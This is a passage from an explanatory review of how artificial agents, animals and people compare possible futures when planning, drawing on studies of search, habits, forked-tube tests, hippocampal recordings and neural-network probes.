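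There are two reasons to be careful about the gains. First, a search program produced the training examples of alternative Sokoban plans and labelled each one as solved, unfinished or deadlocked. The branching versions therefore learned from information that the single-rollout version never received, and they may simply have become better at recognising deadlocks. This explanation works less well for Pacman, where both plans succeeded in 96.4% of the training comparisons and whole-plan comparison still helped on every set. Second, imagining two plans takes more computation than imagining one, and the researchers didn't measure computing time.

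### Learning when to compare

These versions of Agima compared futures because they were trained on examples of doing so. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for solving three-box puzzles, to see how it would use its imagination without a prescribed format.

The researchers started one training run from a version of the model that had learned both single rollouts and whole-plan comparison. Before the run, it wrote a second plan in about 80% of the test puzzles, usually because it had set out from the start to compare two. After 200 rounds, it did so in about 31%, and only when it had predicted that its first plan would fail. When the researchers carried out the rejected first plans, 95.5% to 100% of them failed, depending on the test set. The model sometimes wrote a third plan, though none of its training examples had contained one.

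Across 400 test puzzles with three or four boxes, its success rose from 30.3% to 41.0%, while the average number of moves it imagined fell from 27.8 to 22.2. A version with local branching improved more, from 30.0% to 50.3%, and opened more of its branches at positions where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable. A version without pictures learned to solve some of the training puzzles, but its success on the test sets stayed near zero.

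The model still often fails to detect that a plan is bad. At the end of training, it failed on 59% of the puzzles but wrote a second plan on only 31%. So on at least 28% of the puzzles, it wrote only one plan and that plan failed.

Stopping at the first plan that seems to work suits Sokoban, where a solution either works or doesn't. It would suit the bridge problem less well, because a robot that imagined Route B first would predict that the route reaches the depot, settle for 4 points and never consider reading the board.

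### Traps and patchy cover

Comparing futures should help most when an action that looks good now does harm later and the agent can't undo it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this with language models that answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts, say from a film to its director and from there to a birthplace. They kept the model, the facts and the way of scoring steps the same, and changed only how the model chose its next link:

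| Way of choosing | Correct answers on the hardest question set | Fell for a trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Take the link that looks best | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| Keep several routes, ranked by how good each step looks (beam search) | 63.3% | 71.9% |
| Look a few steps ahead along each option | 66.5% | 23.6% |
| Search a tree, take one step and plan again | 71.8% | 17.8% |

A trap is a link that looks best at first but leads to a poor result. Beam search also compares alternatives, but it took more traps than the simplest method because it ranks routes by how good each step looks rather than where it leads. All the methods did about equally well when Wang and colleagues forced them to take the right first step, and all failed when forced into the trap. Nearly all the benefit of looking ahead therefore came from choosing the right first step.

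Looking ahead can also help when no single step is fatal but the best route depends on what another agent does. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal that crosses a grid to reach safety while a predator hunts it. Some prey planned before each move by searching a tree of up to 5,000 imagined situations, enough to look about six moves ahead on a trip of at least fourteen. Other prey chose from a stock of paths that had worked for the planners, favouring those that had done well before. They followed the chosen path to the end whatever the predator did, so they were carrying out a linear stored plan open loop.

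In open terrain, the stored paths worked as well as planning, no matter how far the prey could see. They did as well in dense clutter too. In both, the successful routes were much alike, and many followed the edge of the grid, so planners had little to choose between. Planning was better only in medium clutter, where patches of cover alternate with open ground, much as in a savanna. There the planners hid, doubled back and lured the predator to the wrong side of an obstacle. To do this, they had to see far enough to know where the predator was. Planners in this terrain that could see at most five squares ahead survived no more often than far-sighted prey on stored paths.

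Even in patchy terrain, prey that planned only some of the time survived about as often as prey that planned before every move. Mugan and MacIver built this hybrid to follow stored paths through places with few connections and to plan when it was entering or crossing well-connected ones.

The experiment probably overstates the advantage of comparing futures, though. Prey on a stored path ignore the predator completely. A next-step agent with a learned response to each position of the predator would have been a stronger rival, because it could react without planning, but Mugan and MacIver didn't include one. They also gave the planners a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves, which few real animals could have.

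### The same budget spent another way

A program that searches a tree with a language model may call the model hundreds of times. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reports that such programs are often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods that prompt a model repeatedly, and proposes branching only at steps that need it. The model could use the same computation to attempt the whole task several times or keep revising one answer, so comparing tree search with a single attempt is unfair.

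Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, compared these options on mathematics problems. Each method could generate the same amount of text per problem. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and averaged over three budgets, the results were:

| Use of the budget | Hardest problems in MATH500 | AIME competition problems |
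|---|---|---|
| Revise one answer repeatedly | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| Make separate attempts and keep the best | 42.7% | 4.8% |
| Standard tree search | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| Tree search that branches less as the budget runs out | 43.4% | 8.7% |

On the MATH500 problems, separate attempts beat standard tree search and nearly matched the improved version. The trees did better on the harder AIME problems, but with only 60 problems, the gap between 4.8% and 8.7% is about two problems. The budget also didn't count the work of the second model, which scores partial solutions, and tree search needs many more of those scores.

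Agents that use tools show a similar pattern. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4.1 on the GAIA research tasks. The agent succeeded 55.8% of the time with one attempt per task, and 63.0% when it made four complete attempts and a judging model picked the best answer. Choosing among four candidates at every step reached 58.8%, beam search reached 57.0%, and a tree search only matched the single attempt. The team held the number of candidates fixed, but not the amount of text, so this isn't strictly an equal-compute comparison.

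The team attributes the poor results of beam and tree search to the judge, because both methods rely on it to assess unfinished work. When the judge scored each candidate separately instead of comparing them side by side, tree search fell to 50.9%, below the result for a single attempt. A finished answer is probably easier to judge than a half-finished one, which would favour complete attempts. But repeating complete attempts is only possible if the agent can restart the task.

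Tree search does better when the score comes from outside the model, for example from running code. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) found that their adaptive tree search, which grows wider or deeper as needed, consistently beat repeated sampling and standard tree search on programming tasks. In *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, Fang and Wang (2026) gave every method the same number of evaluations. On the hardest programming problems, their tree search solved 19.1%, standard tree search 18.1% and the adaptive method 17.1%. The kind of tree search matters little, since these gaps are small and standard tree search beat the adaptive method here, reversing the earlier result.

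Fang and Wang also compared a tree with a single chain of revisions, using a model that repeatedly redesigns a program for answering questions. The chain always continued from its latest design, while the tree could go back to an earlier one. The tree's best design scored 91.0 on average and the chain's 89.3, a difference within the variation between runs. The tree was clearly cheaper, at $15.26 against $36.70, because the chain had to reread an ever longer history. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model looks for surprising patterns in data, and tree search found more of them within 500 evaluations than separate attempts or a single chain did.

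The branches in these programming and data tasks are all candidate answers that the program can save and reload. The tasks therefore test how to organise a search, and only indirectly test how much foresight helps an agent whose actions have lasting effects. Wang and colleagues come closer to testing that. They plotted accuracy against the total amount of text each method used and found that their tree search was more accurate than the short-sighted methods with a similar amount of text or less. It also kept improving when allowed more text, while the others soon levelled off.

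### When training has absorbed the search

An agent may need little search when it acts if it has already learned from searching. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the two in MuZero, the program that searches a tree with a learned model. They trained versions of it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a small board. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full program 100%:

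| Where the program searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Only to work out what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes during training, and when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training, which stored what it found in the network. Once trained, the network could usually act without searching, with little loss in performance. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the program has to swing a two-jointed pendulum upright. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

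A cache covers familiar situations best, which helps explain why search at the moment of choice adds so little for MuZero in Sokoban when imagination made such a difference to Agima. MuZero's test puzzles were like the ones it had trained on, while Agima's had twice as many boxes. Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero on a few mazes in a small version of Pacman and tested it on new ones. Search with a perfect simulator helped, especially when the program had seen few mazes in training, but the scores levelled off well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. Search can't fully replace experience of new situations if the estimates that guide it were learned in other ones.

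Language-model agents can also learn to nearly match the results of tree search without running one. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues' step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, or 77.8% with their tree search added. A model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% by reasoning in text, without searching a tree.

Branching can also make such training more efficient. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares training on practice runs that branch from shared beginnings with training on separate runs, using equal budgets of text and tool use. On one group of question sets, the model trained on branching runs scored 112% higher than the one trained on separate runs when the budget was about two complete runs per question. With eight times that budget, it scored 6.5% to 10% higher.

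### Errors that compound

A rollout's accuracy depends on the world model, and each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and one wrong step makes the rest wrong. A 5-step rollout is then entirely correct with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and a 20-step rollout with probability about 0.36.

Agima's results in mazes show this kind of decline. It reached the goal 59% of the time when it saw the real maze every three moves, 40% with every five, 21% with every ten and 3% when it saw only the starting position. The version without pictures did worse, scoring 54%, 23%, 2% and 0%, so imagination delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes one remedy for language-model agents. A system called WALL-E corrects its world model with rules learned from the real environment, which recovers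 much of the value that planning loses when the model's predictions drift.

More search can lower performance. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained versions of MuZero up to 625 simulations per move, though most had trained with 50 or fewer, and the median score fell by 4.7 points. In the new Pacman mazes, scores began to fall at about 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with the perfect simulator.

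A perfect simulator doesn't prevent that eventual fall because the program still has to estimate how good each imagined situation is. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tries every possible action in turn, performance collapsed, even with perfect predictions. The network had learned accurate values only for the kinds of situations its own choices led to. A search that also tries actions the network would never choose reaches situations with unreliable values, and then picks the action with the highest value. The usual search does better because the network's move probabilities keep it close to the situations the network learned to value accurately.

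Searches with language models have the same weakness. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), extra rollouts can lower accuracy when the scoring is imperfect. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports such a decline on arithmetic problems with an AlphaZero-style search, but traces it to the rule for choosing which branch to explore. With a different rule and the same model, accuracy rose steadily as the search grew, so poor predictions or scores aren't always the cause of a decline.

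An agent can also use a perfect world model badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that handle text and images an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions before taking them. On average across four kinds of task, six models did worse with the simulator than without it, one did the same and two did slightly better. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of the tasks. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling through, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its average fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to use the simulator lowered average performance on all four kinds of task.

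These models are no longer the best available, and nobody had trained them to use a simulator, whereas the researchers trained Agima to use its pictures. Some models kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others used the simulator to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead propose several possibilities, simulate each one and then choose.

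## Evidence from animals and people

Researchers study search in a rat or a child by testing how changes affect its choices, or by recording from its brain while it chooses. They can't switch the search off, as they can in MuZero.

### Spoiling the reward

In a test called outcome devaluation, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unpleasant away from the lever, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. Later the rat can press the lever again, but pressing delivers no food, so the rat can't learn during the test that the food has become unpleasant. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found that rats that had earned about 100 rewards in training pressed less after this treatment. Adams found that rats that had earned 500 rewards pressed about as much as before.

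A next-step agent with cached values would keep pressing, because it learned the lever's value when the food was still good. An agent running a stored plan ("press, go to the tray, eat") would also keep pressing. An agent that predicts the food and considers what it is worth now would stop.

However, the rat needs to predict only one step ahead to stop, so stopping doesn't show that it compares branching futures. An agent with a successor representation would also stop, because it combines stored expectations of future states with current rewards.

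Failing the test is also ambiguous because, as Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out in *Hierarchical Action Control*, a confused or forgetful animal would keep pressing too. Researchers often call an action a habit because they found no difference between rats with spoiled food and rats without, which is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Heavily trained rats also stop quickly once the lever delivers the spoiled food, so their habit can still be corrected.

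Researchers have found it hard to produce habits in people this way, but time pressure can reveal them. In an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, one group practised matching four pictures to four keys for 4,000 trials, and another practised for about 40. Both groups then had to swap the keys for two of the pictures. When they had to respond very fast, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did equally well. People apparently still had the old response ready after learning the new one, but could override it if they had a little more time.

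### The two-step task

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task that separates cached values from foresight on every trial. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, used a version with two keys and two slot machines, which we can call red and blue. The left key brings up the red machine 70% of the time and the blue one 30%. The right key does the reverse. The player then presses left or right again to play the machine, and either wins money or doesn't. Each key on each machine pays out with probability 0.7 or 0.2, and these probabilities change at random during the game.

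Suppose the better key on the red machine pays with probability 0.2 and the better key on the blue machine with probability 0.7. A player who works forward from the first choice gets:

- left: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.35
- right: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55

The informative trials are those in which a key brings up its less common machine. Suppose a player presses left, gets the blue machine and wins. A player who relies on cached values will tend to press left again, because left was followed by a win. A player with a world model should press right, because right brings up the blue machine more often.

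| After pressing left | Next-step agent with cached values | Agent running a stored sequence | Agent that predicts the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red machine, win | Left again | Both keys again | Left again |
| Blue machine, win | Left again | Both keys again | Right |
| Red machine, no win | Less likely to press left | Less likely to repeat the sequence | Less likely to press left |
| Blue machine, no win | Less likely to press left | Less likely to repeat the sequence | More likely to press left |

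Daw and colleagues found a mixture, and so did Dezfouli and Balleine with 15 people who played 270 trials each. A win made players more likely to repeat their first key whichever machine had come up, but the effect was stronger when the usual machine had come up. The common interpretation is that people have two systems, one with cached values and one with a world model, and that some third process sets how much weight each gets.

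Two studies give reason to doubt this interpretation. In 2015 Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed that an agent could produce the pattern of foresight with rules such as "after a win on the blue machine, press right". Such an agent treats the last trial's result as part of its present situation and looks up a response, so it is a next-step agent. Conversely, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people who received clearer instructions relied almost entirely on a model of the task, so some of what looked like habit may have come from misunderstanding the task.

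In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained very small neural networks, often with one to four units, to predict the choices of people and animals in several reward-learning tasks, including two-step ones. These networks often predicted the choices better than the standard models did. This suggests that neither cached values nor a world model, as researchers usually define them, describes exactly how people and animals choose in these tasks.

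### Habits as short sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that the apparent next-step habits are short linear plans. A player who presses left and then right, and wins, may store "left, right" as one unit. If the player chooses that unit again, it will look as if the win had raised the value of the left key.

An everyday example is a person who chooses between two restaurants and picks the one across the road. This triggers a routine for crossing: walk to the crossing, look left, cross. The choice of restaurant depends on its consequences, but the routine then runs open loop until it ends, when the person can choose again.

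The second key press can distinguish this account from cached values. Suppose a player presses left, gets the red machine, presses right and wins. On the next trial the player presses left again but gets the blue machine. Winning on the red machine is no evidence about the blue one, so a player with a separate cached value for each machine has no new reason to press right, but a player who is repeating the sequence "left, right" will press right anyway.

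Dezfouli and Balleine found that after a win, players who repeated their first key tended to repeat their second key too, even on the other machine. Simply coming to like the second key doesn't explain this, because players who changed their first key after a win repeated the second less than half the time. Neither a liking for the key nor a stored two-key plan predicts a rate below half.

Reaction times also fitted the sequence account. After a win and a repeated first key, players who faced the other machine were faster when they repeated the second key than when they changed it. There was no significant difference after a trial without a win, so switching fingers alone doesn't explain the delay. In a further analysis, players tended to repeat the second key only if they had won, had repeated the first key and took less than 0.437 seconds. Dezfouli and Balleine also fitted eight versions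 of each account to all the choices, and the comparison favoured sequences with about 99% confidence.

Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that their result does not rule out cached values, which could operate alongside the sequences. Players could also choose a whole sequence by its cached value, without predicting what it leads to. Dezfouli and Balleine think they can explain their data without this extra mechanism. Their account is harder to apply to the original task, where players chose between symbols that moved from side to side, so no fixed series of key presses could become a habit. The sample was also small, with only fifteen players.

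A larger experiment supports the idea that stored sequences influence deliberate choices. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023), 100 people pressed keys to match targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12. Occasionally two targets appeared, and participants had to choose the one more likely to earn a reward. They mostly chose well, but they were biased towards the next key in the learned sequence, especially if they had learned it well. Frölich and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people's reliance on cached values in the two-step task doesn't correlate with other measures of habit, although it should if both measured the same thing.

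### The forked tube

The tests so far concern the agent's own actions. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a test of whether children and apes prepare for different possible outcomes of an event they don't control. An experimenter drops a ball or a piece of food into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of two exits. The subject can't tell in advance which one, so the only way to be sure of catching it is to hold a hand under each.

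An agent that imagines a single future will cover one exit and catch the reward half the time, while one that represents that the reward could come out of either exit will cover both from the first trial. A next-step agent might also learn to cover both if it happens to try this and finds that it always works, so the early trials are the most informative.

| Subjects | How they did |
|---|---|
| Children aged 2 | All covered one exit on the first trial |
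| Children aged 3 | About 38% covered both |
| Children aged 4 | About 80% covered both |
| 5 chimpanzees | 3 covered both at some point, then went back to one |
| 5 orangutans | 1 covered both at some point, then went back to one |
| 4 monkeys | 1 covered both at some point, then went back to one |
| 12 Asian elephants | 1 covered both regularly |

*Three-year-olds' ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities* (Turan-Küçük and Kibbe, 2024) reports the percentages, which come from the 2016 study. *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (Redshaw and Suddendorf, 2024) combines the three studies that produced the ape and monkey results. The elephant results come from *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025). An elephant can cover both exits by bending its trunk into a scoop. One elephant, Nammei,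 did so in 89 of 299 trials on her own, but she covered a single exit most of the time. The other eleven did so 16 times in nearly 2,000 trials, which could be accidental.

It is odd that the apes went back to covering one exit, because an agent that learned only from reward should have kept covering both, which always worked. Redshaw and Suddendorf take the relapse as a sign that the apes had not understood why covering both exits guarantees success, and that seems right. The relapse also suggests that the apes had learned little from the reward.

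Children and apes might fail the forked-tube task for reasons unrelated to imagining futures, such as difficulty using both hands. To test this, Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018), in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare*, gave 32 children aged two and a half a second apparatus, with two separate tubes and a ball in each. The right response was again to put a hand under each exit, but now both balls were certain to arrive. The children were much more likely to cover both exits spontaneously and consistently in this task than with the forked tube. Still, the totals for the two tasks imply that they covered both exits of the forked tube in at least 42% of trials.

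Chimpanzees show a similar difference, but they rarely use two hands even when they should. In *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (Lambert and Osvath, 2018), chimpanzees covered two exits in 24.4% of trials when two rewards were certain to fall, and in 3.4% when one reward would fall from either of two tubes. So their difficulty is probably only partly physical.

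Another possible reason is that they don't understand how tubes work. Seed and Dickerson, in *Future thinking*, note that young children and chimpanzees expect food dropped into a slanted or S-shaped tube to fall straight down, even when the tube has only one exit. A subject with such a poor world model wouldn't know which outcomes were possible.

Turan-Küçük and Kibbe suggest that three-year-olds can imagine both outcomes but don't think of the action that covers both. They showed children videos of two adults, one who put her hands under both exits and one who covered a single exit. Both adults caught the marble every time. Afterwards, three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds, both at choosing the adult who would catch the marble "for sure" and at catching it themselves. Some of the children who caught it may have copied what they saw, but copying doesn't explain how they picked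 the right adult when both had succeeded equally often. If Turan-Küçük and Kibbe are right, many three-year-olds can represent the chance branch but fail earlier in planning, when an agent proposes actions to consider.

Redshaw and Suddendorf acknowledge that four-year-olds who pass may match one hand to each exit without thinking about where the ball will go.

### One possibility taken as fact

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey argued in 2020 that young children often simulate one possibility and treat it as fact. A task with three cups can illustrate this. Behind a screen, the experimenter hides one prize in a cup that stands alone and another in one of a pair of cups, so the child can't see which of the pair holds it. The child then chooses one cup. The single cup certainly contains a prize, while each cup in the pair has a 0.5 probability of containing one.

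A child who picks at random will choose the single cup a third of the time, while one who represents both possibilities for the pair should always choose it. On Leahy and Carey's account, a child imagines the second prize in one cup of the pair, say the left, and takes that as settled. The child then thinks two cups hold prizes, has no reason to prefer either, and chooses the single cup half the time.

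Three-year-olds often choose from the pair. Leahy found a similar pattern in a task where children try to catch a marble by putting a container under a straight slide, which is certain to work, or under one arm of a forked slide. Three- and four-year-olds mostly chose the straight slide, but both age groups sometimes chose an arm of the fork. Some children may represent both possibilities while others settle on one. It could also be that the children understand the task but sometimes lose track of it. Both explanations could produce the same group average.

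In the bridge problem, Leahy and Carey's child is like a robot that imagines the bridge down, believes that it is down, and goes through the door. The robot has a world model and can run a rollout, but it has no way to mark the result as only one possible outcome.

In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees prepare for alternative outcomes. They put a piece of food on each of two platforms and dropped a stone through a tube above them. The stone would tip the platform it hit and send the food out of reach unless the chimpanzee held that platform steady. When the tube was forked, so that the stone could hit either platform, the chimpanzees steadied both in 72% of trials. When the tube was straight and led to only one platform, they steadied both in 49%.

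Redshaw and Suddendorf disagree. The chimpanzees held both platforms in about half of the trials where only one was in danger, so they could have done this without thinking about possibilities. On the first trial there was almost no difference, with 8 of 16 holding both under the forked tube and 7 of 16 under the straight one. Since there were two pieces of food, a chimpanzee might also have wanted to protect both, and paid more attention to each platform when a tube pointed at it. The original forked-tube task avoids this problem because it has only one reward.

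The 23-point difference between the conditions is still some evidence that chimpanzees don't always imagine one definite path for the stone, since a chimpanzee that did would have had no reason to hold both platforms more often under the fork. But extra attention explains the difference about as well. A version of the experiment with one piece of food that could be lost in two ways would be a better test.

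### Rats at a fork

Recordings from the brain are especially useful here because behaviour leaves so many explanations open. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in a particular place. As Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) explain in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, researchers first learn which cells fire where as a rat runs through a maze. They can then infer a location from the firing at each moment. This is usually where the rat is, but sometimes it is somewhere else.

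By the 1930s, psychologists had noticed that rats at a fork sometimes stop and look one way and then the other. Edward Tolman thought the rats were trying out the options in their heads. Edwin Guthrie objected that this theory left the rat "buried in thought" and did not explain how it came to act.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded neural activity in rats at such a fork. The location decoded from this activity ran ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other. According to the review *The hippocampus and exploration*, these sweeps became more common early in training and rarer once the rats could predict the outcome of a simple choice. Looking back and forth follows the same pattern. This is what we would expect if the rats simulated the paths while they learned and relied on cached foresight afterwards.

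Sweeps at a pause are too slow for an animal that has to choose while running. In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) found a faster pattern in rats approaching a fork. At times, the decoded location alternated between the left and right arms, switching with each cycle of a brain rhythm of about 8 cycles per second. Each cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds, so a rat running at 50 centimetres per second would cover about 12 centimetres while both arms were represented once. When the researchers shuffled the order of the cycles, this much alternation appeared in only about 0.3% of cases. The alternation often happened while the rat was running fast, without looking back and forth, and the cells' alternating firing was more common before the choice than after it.

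These recordings are the most direct evidence that an animal represents different futures that could follow from the same moment. The rat was going to take only one arm, so activity representing the other arm can't be a record of where it was or a preview of where it would go. The arms were also options the rat could choose between, unlike the two exits of the forked tube.

It is unclear whether the rat compares the two arms. The decoded activity didn't reliably predict which arm it would take. The cycling might supply options that another part of the brain scores, or it might just keep a map of the surroundings ready for use. Researchers can decode two arms from the firing even if no other part of the rat's brain uses it to tell them apart. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* (Redshaw, 2024) adds that an animal could represent two futures, and even choose between them, without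 understanding that only one can happen. Such an animal would have choice branches but might still fail the forked-tube test.

To compare the arms, the rat's brain would need to estimate what each is worth. In 2009 Matthijs van der Meer and David Redish found that cells in the ventral striatum that respond to reward also fire when a rat reaches a choice point, before any reward has arrived. In 2024 Loren Frank's laboratory, where Kay and colleagues had made their recordings, reported on rats foraging in a larger maze where the chances of reward kept changing. Activity representing the alternative paths ahead varied with their relative value and predicted the rats' next choices. This activity looks much more like a comparison, but the correlation doesn't show that it caused the choices.

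Interfering with the hippocampus gives some causal evidence about its role in planning. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal damage made worse choices when the location of a reward kept moving. Such damage also harms memory, so the worse choices might not reflect a problem with planning specifically. In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody trained rats on a two-step task and temporarily silenced the hippocampus. The rats' choices then showed less of the pattern that comes from predicting the second step. This links the hippocampus to using a world model, but it doesn't show that the rats used the model by cycling between paths.

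In *Skipping ahead*, Robinson and Brandon (2021) propose that a circuit linking the hippocampus with the prefrontal cortex keeps the alternatives in separate cycles. In the work they review, prefrontal cells fired less closely in time with the hippocampal rhythm before errors. Silencing a relay between the two regions also abolished activity that predicted the rat's next turn. To test whether rats compare the alternatives, researchers could disrupt the cycles for one arm only and see whether the rat then misjudges that arm.

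### How people cut the tree

Comparing futures is easier to show in people than in animals, because people can report doing it and can solve problems they have never seen. It is harder to find out which futures they leave out. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues had people plan up to eight moves through a network of six places, with two moves available at each. Eight moves give 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. Each move had a fixed gain or loss, which participants had learned beforehand.

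Participants tended to stop following a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. Suppose one sequence loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another gains 20 and then loses 20. The first is worth 70 points overall and the second is worth nothing, but a person who stops at the 70-point loss never reaches the gain that follows. Participants did this even when it was clearly harmful, and a dislike of losses in themselves didn't explain it. Those with more symptoms of low mood did it more, though they were not ill.

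Unlike alpha-beta search, the participants' rule can discard a sequence that would have changed the decision. It resembles the immediate aversion of Dennett's rudimentary Popperian creatures, except that the participants' aversion arises partway through an imagined sequence. The rule probably works well enough where later gains seldom make up for large losses.

People can also adjust how they search. Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) made planning visible by hiding the values along several routes and having people click to uncover them. Participants changed the order in which they looked, and when they stopped, to suit the problem. Their searches broadly resembled those of a model that weighs the benefit of each further look against its downside, but differed in systematic ways.

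Researchers have long disagreed about whether experts look further ahead. In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters chose better moves than weaker players without searching much deeper, which suggested that they had better cached knowledge. But chess is so complicated that it is hard to estimate how far ahead a player has looked. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted each player's moves with a model that scores positions by a weighted sum of features, as traditional chess programs do. The model extends the most promising line of play, discards poor moves and sometimes leaves out a feature.

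Planning depth in the fitted model increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and among a large number of people who played on their phones. Depth had to be inferred because nobody observed the moves players imagined, but the model also predicted how long they took and where they looked. Experts also remembered and reconstructed positions better. Expertise in this game thus seems to improve both memory for positions and depth of search, and the better memory may help make deeper search possible.

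In 2015 Huys and colleagues returned to the six-place task and found that people broke long problems into shorter ones with subgoals. Within each part, people combined a short search with greedy steps, and they still stopped exploring a sequence of moves when it reached a large loss. With practice, individuals came to favour particular sequences for reaching a subgoal and reused them as units. The same person might therefore compare possible futures, take a greedy next step and run a stored plan in a single session.

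## Evidence from trained neural networks

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them while it runs, which nobody can do with a rat. That makes traces of possible futures much easier to find, but they are still easy to misread. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three claims about a network that chooses between actions:

- Content: the network contains information about a possible future.
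- Computation: the network constructed that information, for example by working out what would follow from an action.
- Guidance: the information affected which action the network chose.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A researcher might find "Route B takes 6 steps" inside the bridge robot just before it takes Route A. Someone may have loaded that number into the robot's memory, in which case the robot didn't compute it. The robot may also have ignored the number when it chose.

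Researchers usually look for content by training a probe, a small model that predicts something from the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They test for guidance by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Computation is the hardest to show because researchers have to trace how the network formed the information.

### The path not taken

Sion looked for rejected futures in Gemma-4-31B, an open language model from Google. The model reads the rules of a small made-up map, in which the letters A and B each lead along a separate chain of randomly named places to a reward. It then has to answer with the letter that leads to the better reward. It could do the task in trials, answering correctly on all 60 short problems and 48 of 60 longer ones.

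Sion first planned to predict the last place on the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot maps checked, this was the place with the smallest reward in the text, so a program could find it without following any path. Sion then changed the target to the second place on that branch, recorded the model's activations just before it answered, and trained a probe to pick this place from six candidates.

The maps came in pairs with different rejected branches, and the probe had to be right about both. On 293 new pairs, the probe scored 0.020, compared with 0.028 (1/36) expected from random guessing. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's answer, and no activations, scored 0.195.

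The low score doesn't show that the information was absent, because the probe was a poor instrument. It identified each candidate by name alone and couldn't even pick out places that the text linked directly to the chosen letter. A better probe, which used the activations from the point where the model read each name, scored about 0.69. But this score doesn't show that the information was present, because a decoder could find the answer by elimination. Only two places were two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a decoder could identify the one on the chosen branch and pick the other, just as anyone who can tell that the bridge robot will take Route A can name the route it won't take. A decoder that did this scored 0.82.

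Sion therefore designed maps in which elimination doesn't work. The rejected branch splits into a path to a reward and a dead end of the same length. The maps come in pairs that swap these two paths but keep the chosen branch and all the names the same. The rules are ordered so that the activations for the candidates' names are also identical. A decoder that uses only the names and the model's choice must give the same answer for both maps in a pair, so it can't do better than 0.5.

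This time the probe passed two sensitivity checks. It picked the first place on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 89% of the time, and it identified how that branch continued 0.756 of the time. For the rejected branch, its accuracy was 0.521, which is consistent with chance. That accuracy rose to 0.703 when the order of the rules let the activations for the names differ too, but the probe could then use those differences as well.

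The 0.521 score rules out little because it comes from one kind of probe, applied to one model at one point in the text. If the true figure were about 0.52, even a new test with 600 groups of maps would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. The model could also compare the two branches without keeping the places along them, since it needs only their rewards. A higher score wouldn't have proved that the model simulated the rejected path forwards, because the model could have worked backwards from the reward. Sion did not test whether any such information guides the model's choice.

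### Later moves in a chess network

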